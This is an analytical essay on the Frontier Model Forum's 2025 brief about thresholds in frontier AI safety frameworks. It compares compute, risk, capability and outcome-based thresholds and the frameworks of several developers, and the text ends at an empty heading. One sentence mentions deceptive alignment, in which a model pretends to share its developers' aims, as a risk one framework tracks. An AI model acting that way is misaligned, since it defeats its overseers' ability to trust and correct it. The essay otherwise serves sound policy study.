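# The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

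## What the brief is and why it was written

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* is a five-page issue brief, dated 7 February 2025, from the Frontier Model Forum (the Forum), a non-profit funded by six large AI companies. It covers how developers of the most advanced AI models decide in advance when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. The point at which that need arises is called a threshold. The Forum compares four kinds of threshold and, with some reservations, favours the kind that developers with published rules were already mostly using.

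"Frontier AI" is the industry's term for general-purpose models at or near the state of the art, a group that changes as newer models come out.

### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum on 26 July 2023 with four aims: to advance safety research, identify best practices for responsible development, share knowledge with governments and others, and support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer (Anthropic, 2023). The Forum announced in May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul, that Amazon and Meta had joined. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (December 2025) lists a board with one member from each of these six firms and operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 financial year. Four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs.

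To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. Every member therefore already had, or had promised, the kind of rules the brief discusses.

The Forum has the US tax status of a business association. Its members fund it through fees and oversee it through representatives. It does not lobby, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page, but on the day it was founded a Fortune reporter called it possibly the first true AI lobby (Confino, 2023, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be*...). Whether it lobbies depends partly on what counts as lobbying. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists several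 comments to US agencies on AI policy, and testimony to a House subcommittee in June 2026. It seems fair to read the brief as the position of an interested party with unusually good access to the people who write and apply these rules.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which helped found the Forum, are planning another joint body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as a self-regulatory organisation modelled on the one that oversees US brokers. The three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

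### Safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks from its most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief published on 8 November 2024, divides a framework into five parts.

The developer first names the dangers it will watch for, which in practice are mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and with cyberattacks. It works out how someone might use a model to cause each harm, then sets thresholds and explains why it chose them. Next it tests its models, before release and sometimes during training, to see whether any has reached a threshold. If one has, the developer applies the safeguards that the framework assigns to that threshold, such as protection against theft of the model or limits on how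 the public can use it. If it has no effective safeguards, it restricts further development and public release until it does. The rest of the framework covers governance, meaning who checks that the developer follows its own rules and how it may change them.

This arrangement depends mostly on thresholds. Test results can inform a release decision only if the developer has decided which results would be concerning, and the developer needs a scale of danger to match safeguards to dangers.

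When the Forum wrote its November brief, only a handful of firms had published frameworks. The brief cited those of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Magic, a smaller AI developer. Many more firms had promised to publish one. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* include all six members of the Forum, along with xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. The commitments are voluntary, and signatories agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France was to host in February 2025.

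According to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) says each company must set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The company must assess whether a model has breached these thresholds and monitor how close it is to doing so. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, explain how it arrived at the thresholds, and describe specific situations in which the risk would be intolerable. It may continue developing and deploying a model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards could achieve that, it promises not to develop or deploy the model at all.

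The text is much less specific about what a threshold should consist of. Companies may define thresholds by what a model can do, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place, by the setting in which people use the model, or by "other relevant risk factors". The amount of computation used to train a model is not on the list, though the last item could cover it. The signatories therefore had to set thresholds within nine months but could choose almost any kind. Governments had not settled the question either. At the end of the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds of their own, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*.

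### From the November brief to the February brief

Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, said in the British announcement that he looked forward to working with others to put the commitments into practice. The November brief, which the Forum described as a preliminary consensus among its members, was one result. Frameworks had so far largely used capability thresholds, which specify something a model can do that would be unacceptably dangerous without safeguards. The Forum called this "current best practice", but noted that research was still under way and that firms might also define thresholds by the likelihood or severity of particular harms. It promised that later briefs would explain how capability, compute and quantitative risk thresholds differ, and the strengths and weaknesses of each.

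The February brief does this, as promised, and adds a fourth kind, the outcome-based threshold. That kind was very new. The footnote cites a Meta post from 3 February 2025, four days before the brief.

The Forum had called capability thresholds best practice three months before it published its comparison of the alternatives in February, which affects how much weight the comparison's conclusion deserves. The conclusion may still be right, and the Forum is open about the weaknesses of capability thresholds. But the brief is closer to a reasoned defence of its members' existing practice than to an open comparison in which any of the options might have been chosen.

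The brief came out on 7 February, days before the Paris summit and the deadline for publishing frameworks. That same day, officials added further organisations to the list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The brief can hardly have shaped frameworks due that month. More plausibly, the Forum wanted it available while people discussed them. Its stated purpose is to inform public understanding, and at the summit the Forum held a side event on how to harmonise frameworks and move towards global standards.

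### What counts as a threshold, and why set it early

In the brief, the Frontier Model Forum defines thresholds as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted" to avoid unacceptable outcomes. "Predefined" means that a developer sets the threshold before seeing its test results, rather than deciding afterward how worried to be. "Additional action" includes a deeper inspection of the model and, in some cases, heightened safeguards.

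The Forum uses "threshold" more broadly than the Seoul commitments, where it means the level at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the developer reduces it. In the Forum's usage, a threshold can also be the point at which a developer examines a model more closely, even though the model may prove harmless. This matters for the rest of the argument because a measure far too crude to show that a model is dangerous may still be good enough to pick out models for testing. The broader usage is also ambiguous, since two developers could each report that they have "set thresholds" when one has promised to run more tests and the other has promised to withhold the model.

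The phrase "notions of risk" is also loose. Most thresholds in use describe an ability, which the developer treats as a sign that the risk has become too high. They don't specify an amount of risk, although the Forum's reference elsewhere in the brief to clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk suggests that they do.

The Forum gives two reasons for fixing thresholds before development begins. The first is that preparing for CBRN and advanced cyber risks, which safety frameworks mostly deal with, may take a lot of time and resources before a release. Suppose a developer discovers in its final round of tests that a model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen. It probably can't build monitoring that reliably catches such requests, or secure the model against a capable thief, in the week before launch, so it would have to delay the release or go ahead without enough protection.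 If it had set the threshold a year earlier, it could have built the safeguards while training the model. The second reason is that early thresholds give regulators, and companies that deploy other firms' models, time to prepare as well.

This seems right, but a developer that sets its thresholds early does so when it knows least about the risks. The Forum itself describes the understanding of AI risk as nascent and the technology as fast moving. Some early thresholds will turn out to be set at the wrong level. The Seoul commitments allow signatories to correct them if they publish the change and their reasons. But a company could also change a threshold because it is inconvenient, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the difference.

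The other reason is accountability. The Forum argues that without thresholds set beforehand, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc, and it gets harder to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. The Forum does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a company that has already paid to develop a model and faces competitors will tend to see an ambiguous test result as acceptable. If the company set a threshold earlier, its staff and outside overseers can check its decision against that threshold.

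How much accountability this produces depends on who does the checking. The Forum mentions only "any potential external oversight that may be required", which doesn't commit anyone to oversight. The Seoul text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but doesn't specify who should assess it. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) is stricter, arguing that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and governments should be able to enforce them. It also warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold. Fixing a threshold years in advance rules out one way of cheating, but a company that sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result can still underestimate the risk.

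### The Forum's conclusion and what the brief leaves out

The Frontier Model Forum concludes that capability thresholds are an effective compromise because they are more closely linked to danger than compute thresholds (based on the amount of computation used in training) and easier to measure than risk thresholds (limits on the estimated probability and size of a harm). It says that outcome-based thresholds, which are set by starting from a harmful outcome and testing whether a model would make it possible, may also be a promising compromise.

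The brief then names two questions that need more research. One is how a developer should decide that a model has crossed a threshold. The brief's example of a dangerous capability is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Instructions that a virologist could follow might be useless to a student, so a developer has to decide whom they must be clear to. It also has to choose between watching people try to follow the instructions in a laboratory and scoring the model on written questions, and the two methods could give different answers. Two careful companies might therefore disagree about whether the same model has crossed the same threshold.

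The Forum also leaves partly open how developers should use different kinds of threshold together. It recommends compute thresholds at best as an initial filter for models that may deserve further scrutiny, so developers presumably need another kind of threshold after that. But the Forum gives no rule for cases where two kinds of threshold conflict, for instance when a model has a dangerous capability but the estimated risk is still low.

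The brief proposes no threshold, gives no figures, and includes no worked example of how to derive a threshold. It cites aviation as an industry in which regulators set acceptable rates of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but doesn't give a rate. Its passage on compute doesn't give an amount of compute.

The brief has only eight footnotes. Two refer to the Seoul commitments, and two cite *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which regards risk thresholds as more principled than capability thresholds. The others cite a Google DeepMind study of how language models change with scale, two papers on compute thresholds, and Meta's post, which is the only description of a developer's own framework approach that the brief cites. The brief does not name the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, although all three had published one by then and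 all three belong to the Forum, Google DeepMind through Google. The Forum left the firm-by-firm comparison to later papers.

The brief's main factual claim, that capability thresholds are the most common kind, has no footnote or count to support it, but it is probably true. The research non-profit METR had compared the published policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to test whether models are approaching capability thresholds. But firms that use the same kind of threshold can still set it at quite different levels or measure it with different tests, and the brief has no evidence on either point.

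## Four kinds of threshold and the case for each

The Frontier Model Forum compares thresholds mainly by how close they are to harm and how easy they are to measure, and thresholds that do well on one tend to do poorly on the other. Anyone with the training records can calculate compute, but it is only an indirect indicator of harm. An estimate of deaths addresses harm directly, but nobody yet knows how to make a reliable one.

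### Compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The Forum treats compute as a proxy for risk because models trained with more of it have so far tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. About a thousand Nvidia A100 chips, released in 2020, would need a year at full rated speed to perform that many operations. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The best-known American threshold is ten times higher. Executive Order 14110,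 from October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than three weeks before the brief came out. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same number to define a frontier model.

The Forum takes its view of compute largely from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), which argues that compute has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets. A company that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model, so avoiding the rule also lowers the risk. Compute is also expensive, so the rule mostly falls on firms that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide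 which models a regulator should hear about and examine, but leave the choice of safeguards to tests that measure danger better.

The Forum also cites Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which calls existing compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. The American order also set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and at least one model soon exceeded it sixfold without looking clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. Hooker also points out that some small models outperform much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because parameters measure a model's size, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute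 than its size suggests. Her stronger point is that letting a model reason at length, search for information or use tools after training adds little or nothing to its training compute, but can improve performance as much as a several-fold increase in that compute would.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks how limited a role compute thresholds are meant to play and misdescribes the laws that use them. Their reply seems right about false alarms. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer runs some unnecessary tests and fills in some forms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about registration rules, and adds that compute and cost may be the "only tenable proxy available" until governments can evaluate models well. The reply is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be examined more closely.

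Evidence since the brief suggests that such misses are becoming more likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier and generally weaker GPT-4.5. In April 2026 Meta claimed that its new methods could match its earlier model Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute" (Fortune, 2026). This is a company's claim about its own work, but a tenfold saving equals the gap between the American and European thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) adds that a developer could bring a model below the threshold up to the level of one above it by spending more compute each time someone uses it. A threshold that counted this compute would depend on how people use the model as well as on how the developer built it. The effect has limits, since an older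 model may be unable to make good use of a vast amount of extra compute.

Compute may still be useful for sorting models trained at about the same time, but a fixed threshold goes out of date, and it isn't obvious which way to move it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶, which is a reason to raise it if regulators can't examine that many. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to catch a fixed percentile of each year's models, using several measures instead of compute alone. This would keep the workload steady, but it would pick out the top few per cent whether all of that year's models were harmless or most were dangerous.

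The Forum sees compute as at best an initial filter. Heim and Koessler take a similar view, but their argument is mostly about regulators, who need an easy way to find out which models exist. A developer already knows what it is training and can test any of its models, so a compute threshold is less useful in its own safety framework, except to help decide when to run the tests.

### Risk thresholds

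For example, a company with a risk threshold might refuse to release a model that raises the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Koessler and colleagues think this is the right kind of threshold in principle. It is defined by the harm society cares about, so a developer can't set it on a capability that turns out to be harmless. The same unit, such as expected deaths, also works for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. A developer that lacks a shared unit may be strict about one danger and lax about another without noticing.

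Other industries do work this way. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets this limit because manufacturers have long records of how often parts fail and know most of the ways they fail. AI developers have few past incidents to count and don't understand well why models fail. The harms they worry about most depend on people who will look for a way around any safeguard. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them.

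Even with better data, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Regulators disagree about this even for familiar hazards. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The Frontier Model Forum says that people from across the industry and beyond it should be involved in setting such limits for AI. It regards risk thresholds as promising if reliable ways to estimate risk are developed. When the method is uncertain, a company can also more easily underestimate the risk to stay below its threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no one person can easily skew the total estimate.

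Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates one stage earlier, to help set capability thresholds. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on capability tests when it decides about a particular model. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use overall safety goals to decide what equipment a power plant needs. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates only to inform the choice of threshold, alongside expert judgement, because the estimates are too unreliable to determine it.

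### Capability thresholds

The argument for setting a threshold at a dangerous ability is that a model can help someone build a weapon only if it has the relevant abilities, and a developer can test for those before release. The test works the same way on large and small models, so it can identify dangerous models that are efficient enough to fall below a compute threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that a threshold based on capabilities alone may leave out how people will use the system after release. The same ability is more dangerous when more people want to misuse it, or when hospitals and network defenders are badly prepared. Koessler and colleagues similarly complain that companies setting these thresholds seemed to ask whether an ability could possibly lead to disaster, but not how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for instance when few attackers could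 get access to the model.

Capabilities are also harder to measure because people can spend extra compute when using a model. A developer that gives the model ten minutes on a problem may miss what it could do in ten hours, so the reliability of a capability test depends on how much effort goes into drawing out the model's best performance.

### Outcome-based thresholds

The Forum took its fourth kind of threshold from Meta. The developer chooses the outcomes it wants to prevent, writes scenarios describing how someone could use a model to cause them, and tests its model against those scenarios.

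In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta (2025) lists outcomes such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. One scenario for that outcome is a small group that can reliably carry out complex laboratory procedures. Meta identifies the abilities a model would need for each scenario and checks whether the model has all of them at a sufficient level. If it does, Meta runs more realistic tests and assigns one of three levels. A model is "critical" if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta can't reduce the risk, in which case Meta stops development. It is "high" if it gives significant uplift, meaning that it makes people considerably better at the task, and Meta does not release it unless safeguards bring the risk down. Anything less is "moderate", and Meta may release it.

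Meta argues that the same ability can serve good and bad ends, so treating the ability itself as the danger would hold back useful models. The outcomes worth preventing also change more slowly than the technology. This seems an advantage over a list of capabilities, which may need rewriting each time models acquire new ones.

The difficulty is the word "uniquely". The Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), an advocacy group's critique published the day before the brief, asks whether a model would still count if another model, or a small group of human experts, could also make the scenario possible. Under the definition in Meta's appendix, a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this would exclude both of two equally dangerous models. The critique also objects that a model must have every required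 ability to meet the threshold, so one that solves the hardest step but fails an easier one may not count.

Meta still uses the method but has largely dropped that test. The main question in version 2, set out in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and in use by April 2026, is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario. "Uniquely enable" remains in only one of the two routes to the critical level. Meta also changed the baseline against which it judges whether an outcome would be new. In 2025 the baseline included all existing tools and resources. It now excludes general-purpose AI, so an outcome can count as new even if a rival's model already makes it possible. These changes make the framework stricter, but others loosen it. The instruction at the critical level, for example, used to be "stop development" and is now to develop with mitigations.

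The later version also shows how much an outcome-based threshold relies on capability tests. For two of its three cyber outcomes, Meta begins with simple hacking challenges. If the model's chance of solving a challenge within ten attempts stays below 75 per cent in every category, Meta treats its risk as moderate or lower. If it reaches 75 per cent in any category, Meta provisionally treats the model as high-risk until it has faced harder and more realistic tests. In practice, this is a capability threshold tied to a threat scenario. The Forum has moved towards the same position by adding scenarios to capability thresholds. Its later brief on biology, *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), defines these thresholds by abilities "relevant to a threat scenario".

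Meta was still sorting models into these levels in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out that its Muse Wonder models would reach the high level for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, and rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower with safeguards in place. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) now calls the company's rules the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, so the wording may have changed again.

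### One invented model, judged four ways

In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The company must therefore notify the European Commission, but California's law does not count the model as a frontier model, and neither result shows whether the model is dangerous.

The company next tries to estimate the risk. Suppose terrorists attempt five biological attacks a year, a successful attack kills 10,000 people, and the model raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The expected number of additional deaths per year is

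5 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 100.

But the company's experts disagree about the 0.2. Their estimates of the rise range from 0.01 points to a full point, which gives anywhere from 5 to 500 deaths. If the company had set its limit at 50, it would not know whether the model exceeded it. Experience wouldn't settle the question either, because even on the middle estimate the model causes only one additional successful attack per century. Several years without a successful attack would be almost no evidence that the model was safe.

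The uncertainty matters less if the limit falls outside the range of estimates. The lowest estimate is that the model adds about a one-in-2,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The most lenient limit in the survey that Koessler and colleagues cite was one in a million per year for an accident that kills 1,000. A company that adopted this limit would be about 500 times over it even on the lowest estimate, and would not need a better estimate to know that. It could still argue that the model's benefits justify a looser limit, but that would be a dispute about values, and the Forum's point about unreliable estimates would not help to resolve it.

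For a capability test, the company asks 30 biology students to carry out, with the model's help, a harmless laboratory procedure that is about as hard as the most difficult step in making a weapon. The company decided beforehand that the model would cross the threshold if at least 10 students succeeded. Twelve do, so the company must add safeguards, and it can determine this without knowing how many terrorists there are.

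The outcome test uses the same students and compares them with another 30 who have only textbooks and the internet. None of the second group succeeds. If further tests show that the model can help with every other part of the scenario, that nothing else available could, and that the company can't reduce the risk, then under Meta's 2025 rules the model is critical and development stops.

Then a rival releases a tool of similar strength, and 12 out of 30 students succeed with that as well. The scenario could now happen without the company's model, so the model no longer "uniquely" enables it. The model may not even be high-risk, because Meta defined uplift studies as comparisons with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models, and 12 successes in each group would show no uplift. The company may now release a model it previously had to stop developing, although the model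 itself hasn't changed.

This result has some merit, because if attackers can already use the rival's tool, withholding a second one may save very few lives, and the company's estimate of 100 additional deaths should fall too. But the rival may be applying the same rule. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the AI systems they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, each may act recklessly because it expects the others to. The rival might also withdraw its tool or add strong safeguards later, and by then the company could have published a model it can't recall. The model would probably stay at the high level under Meta's version 2, since that test doesn't require uniqueness and the scenario remains in scope. The capability result doesn't change either, because the company set the capability threshold as a number of successes. If it had set the threshold as an improvement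 over the best available tools, the rival's tool would have changed that result too.

### Is a capability threshold the best compromise?

The example supports both of the Frontier Model Forum's reasons for calling capability thresholds an effective compromise. The students' results are a better indicator of danger than the FLOP count, and the company can get them in a few weeks without guessing the number of terrorists.

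This makes capability thresholds a good trigger for action, but they don't set the "clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk" that the Forum expects of a threshold. A threshold of ten successful students out of 30 might correspond to 5 expected deaths a year or to 500, and the expected deaths would change if the number of attackers doubled, even though the threshold stayed the same. Whoever chose ten must have had some view about how much harm was tolerable, but the threshold doesn't record that view, so outsiders can't dispute it.

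So a company that adopts a capability threshold still has to judge the risk, but does so earlier, when it sets the threshold. The judgement is no easier then, and a company can skip it by choosing a level of ability that merely sounds alarming. To prevent this, Koessler and colleagues recommend that the company first write down the risk it considers acceptable, then derive the capability threshold from that as well as it can. The Forum doesn't take up this recommendation.

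The comparison with outcome-based thresholds is also less settled than the word "compromise" implies, because the Forum gives no reason for ranking them below capability thresholds. The "uniquely" test in Meta's first attempt was seriously flawed because of the baseline Meta chose, but Meta removed most of the flaw while keeping the outcomes and scenarios. Those scenarios describe who would use the ability and what harm would follow, which a capability threshold alone does not. They still don't include how likely that harm is or how much of it the company would accept.

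## Where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree and differ

The Frontier Model Forum's claim that capability thresholds are the most common kind is fairly accurate, and it is easier to check than the claim that they are the best compromise. But the firms agree less than the Forum's later papers imply, partly because they use the same words, such as "significant", without having settled what those words mean.

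### The frameworks in force in February 2025

On 7 February 2025 Anthropic was following the *Responsible Scaling Policy* it had issued in October 2024. The policy uses capability thresholds in the Forum's sense, one for help with CBRN weapons and one for automating AI research, each with safeguards that Anthropic must put in place once a model reaches it. Google DeepMind was using version 2.0 of its framework, which calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. According to the March 2025 edition of METR's comparison, these covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims.

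OpenAI's use of capability thresholds is less clear. Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, the company scored each model as low, medium, high or critical in several risk categories, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. METR counts these levels as capability thresholds. That seems fair for the score before safeguards, but the score after safeguards, which decided whether OpenAI could release the model, also depended on how well the safeguards worked.

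Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025 had capability thresholds, the same number as in March. The exceptions were Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. The count is slightly high because it includes Meta, whose thresholds the Forum classes as outcome-based, and xAI, whose threshold for biology and chemistry is that a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. xAI's threshold measures how often the model refuses, which is weak evidence of what it could do if it didn't. Without those two firms, the count is seven.

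Developers now have less choice about whether to use capability thresholds. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, requires signatories to define levels of risk in terms of model capabilities and allows them to add risk estimates. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. If a later count finds capability thresholds in every framework, firms may have included them more to comply with the law than because they were persuaded of their merits.

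### The three firms side by side

The Frontier Model Forum compared the frameworks itself in three papers. Its May 2025 brief covers biology. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) covers all the main dangers, and *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) covers cyberattacks. The table shows the frameworks as of January 2026, when the Forum collected their wording for the cyber report.

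| | Anthropic (version 2.2) | OpenAI (version 2) | Google DeepMind (version 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the thresholds | Capability Thresholds | High and Critical capability thresholds | Critical Capability Levels |
| Main biological threshold | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | High: gives novices "meaningful" help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
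| Cyber threshold | None; destructive cyber operations are a capability to investigate | High: removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Baseline for biology | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
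| Test after safeguards | Safeguards withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and the model is well protected against theft by most attackers other than states | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The Forum quotes none |

The Forum's table lists Anthropic's item on cyber operations as a capability threshold, alongside those of the other members. But Anthropic put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that needed more investigation, and wrote that "the exact Capability Threshold and the Required Safeguards are not clear at present". It promised to test models and consult experts, but did not commit to any particular safeguard if a model had the ability. METR describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy the same way.

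The Frontier Model Forum also reports an emerging consensus on two cyber thresholds, one for AI that helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and one for AI that carries out whole attacks on its own. The company wording it collected supports consensus on the second threshold more than on the first. OpenAI and Meta describe end-to-end automation, and Anthropic mentions automating sophisticated attacks. None of the three firms in the table above mentions unskilled attackers in its cyber wording. Among the Forum's six members, only Microsoft refers to low-skilled actors, while Amazon refers to moderately skilled ones.

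### Where the firms agree

The evidence of agreement is stronger for biology. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that all six of its members used slight variations on one threshold, which is met when a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. Anthropic's and OpenAI's versions are very close, since both concern people with a basic technical background. Google DeepMind's differs more because it specifies the actor's resources, not their expertise. A trained virologist with little money, for example, would count as a low-resourced actor but not as a novice.

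The Forum recommends using this threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards, because information alone may not be enough to make a weapon. An attacker also needs a laboratory and dangerous materials. The Forum says no single test is likely to be enough to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, so developers should combine several, covering tasks such as obtaining materials and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. But it doesn't know which combination of results would be sufficient, so the February brief's question about how to decide that a model has crossed a threshold remains mostly unanswered.

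The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report describes a broader agreement, saying that developers typically use two thresholds in sequence. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm if the developer released the model without further safeguards. If a model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards and then applies the second threshold, judging whether the remaining, or "residual", risk is low enough to release the model or continue training it. The developer considers what the model can do, how well the safeguards are likely to work and how well society could cope with an attack.

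This corrects the February brief, which presented capability and risk thresholds mainly as alternatives. In the June account, a developer needs both. It uses the capability threshold to decide when to act, and a judgement about risk, usually without numbers, to decide whether it has done enough. This structure already existed in OpenAI's beta framework, which scored models before and after safeguards, and in Anthropic's 2024 policy, which required separate assessments of capabilities and safeguards. A developer that says it uses capability thresholds is therefore describing how it decides that a model needs attention, while its decision to release the model depends on a much vaguer standard. The Forum quotes a version of that standard for every member except Google. OpenAI's version, "sufficiently minimize", doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's 2024 test was more specific.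 It required that attackers with realistic resources be highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently, but it also set no pass mark.

Anthropic's 2024 policy also required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. A firm with identical thresholds could therefore treat the same model differently if it waited for evidence of danger.

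The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report adds a stage before these two. It suggests that developers could use a compute threshold to select models, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable in ways relevant to the risk. This partly answers the question in the February brief of how to combine different kinds of threshold. The compute threshold and the comparison narrow down which models need full testing, the tests show whether a model has a dangerous capability, and the judgement of residual risk determines what the developer may do with it.

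Anthropic had been doing something similar since 2024. It required a full assessment of any new model with at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model it had fully assessed. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as the number of operations. For example, a model trained with twice as many operations, using methods that make each operation twice as useful, has 2 × 2 = 4 times the effective compute, though its FLOP count has only doubled. Anthropic also required a full assessment after six months of improvements made after training, which partly addresses the criticism that compute thresholds ignore them.

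The Forum is less specific and doesn't say how much compute should count as a signal, which reference model to use or how large a change is "material".

### What "significant" means

All six biological thresholds require a model to give help that is "significant", "meaningful", "material" or similar, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that developers must use their own judgement about how much help qualifies. Suppose 2 per cent of novices can complete a task without a model and 6 per cent can with one. One company could call the help significant because the model triples the success rate, while another could disagree because 94 per cent of novices still fail. The shared wording doesn't establish which company is right.

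Anthropic gave more detail than the others. It considered attackers who had funding and up to a year to work but started without specialised expertise. It still wrote that it was uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It kept a confidential list of worrying abilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Forum. The secrecy is understandable because a detailed list could help an attacker, but it means the public can't check whether Anthropic's standard is stricter than OpenAI's.

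The firms also differ on how severe a harm must be for their frameworks to cover it. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's current policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats. California's law starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A risk could therefore be catastrophic under the law but not severe enough to be covered by the framework of the company that created it.

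### Fixed and moving baselines

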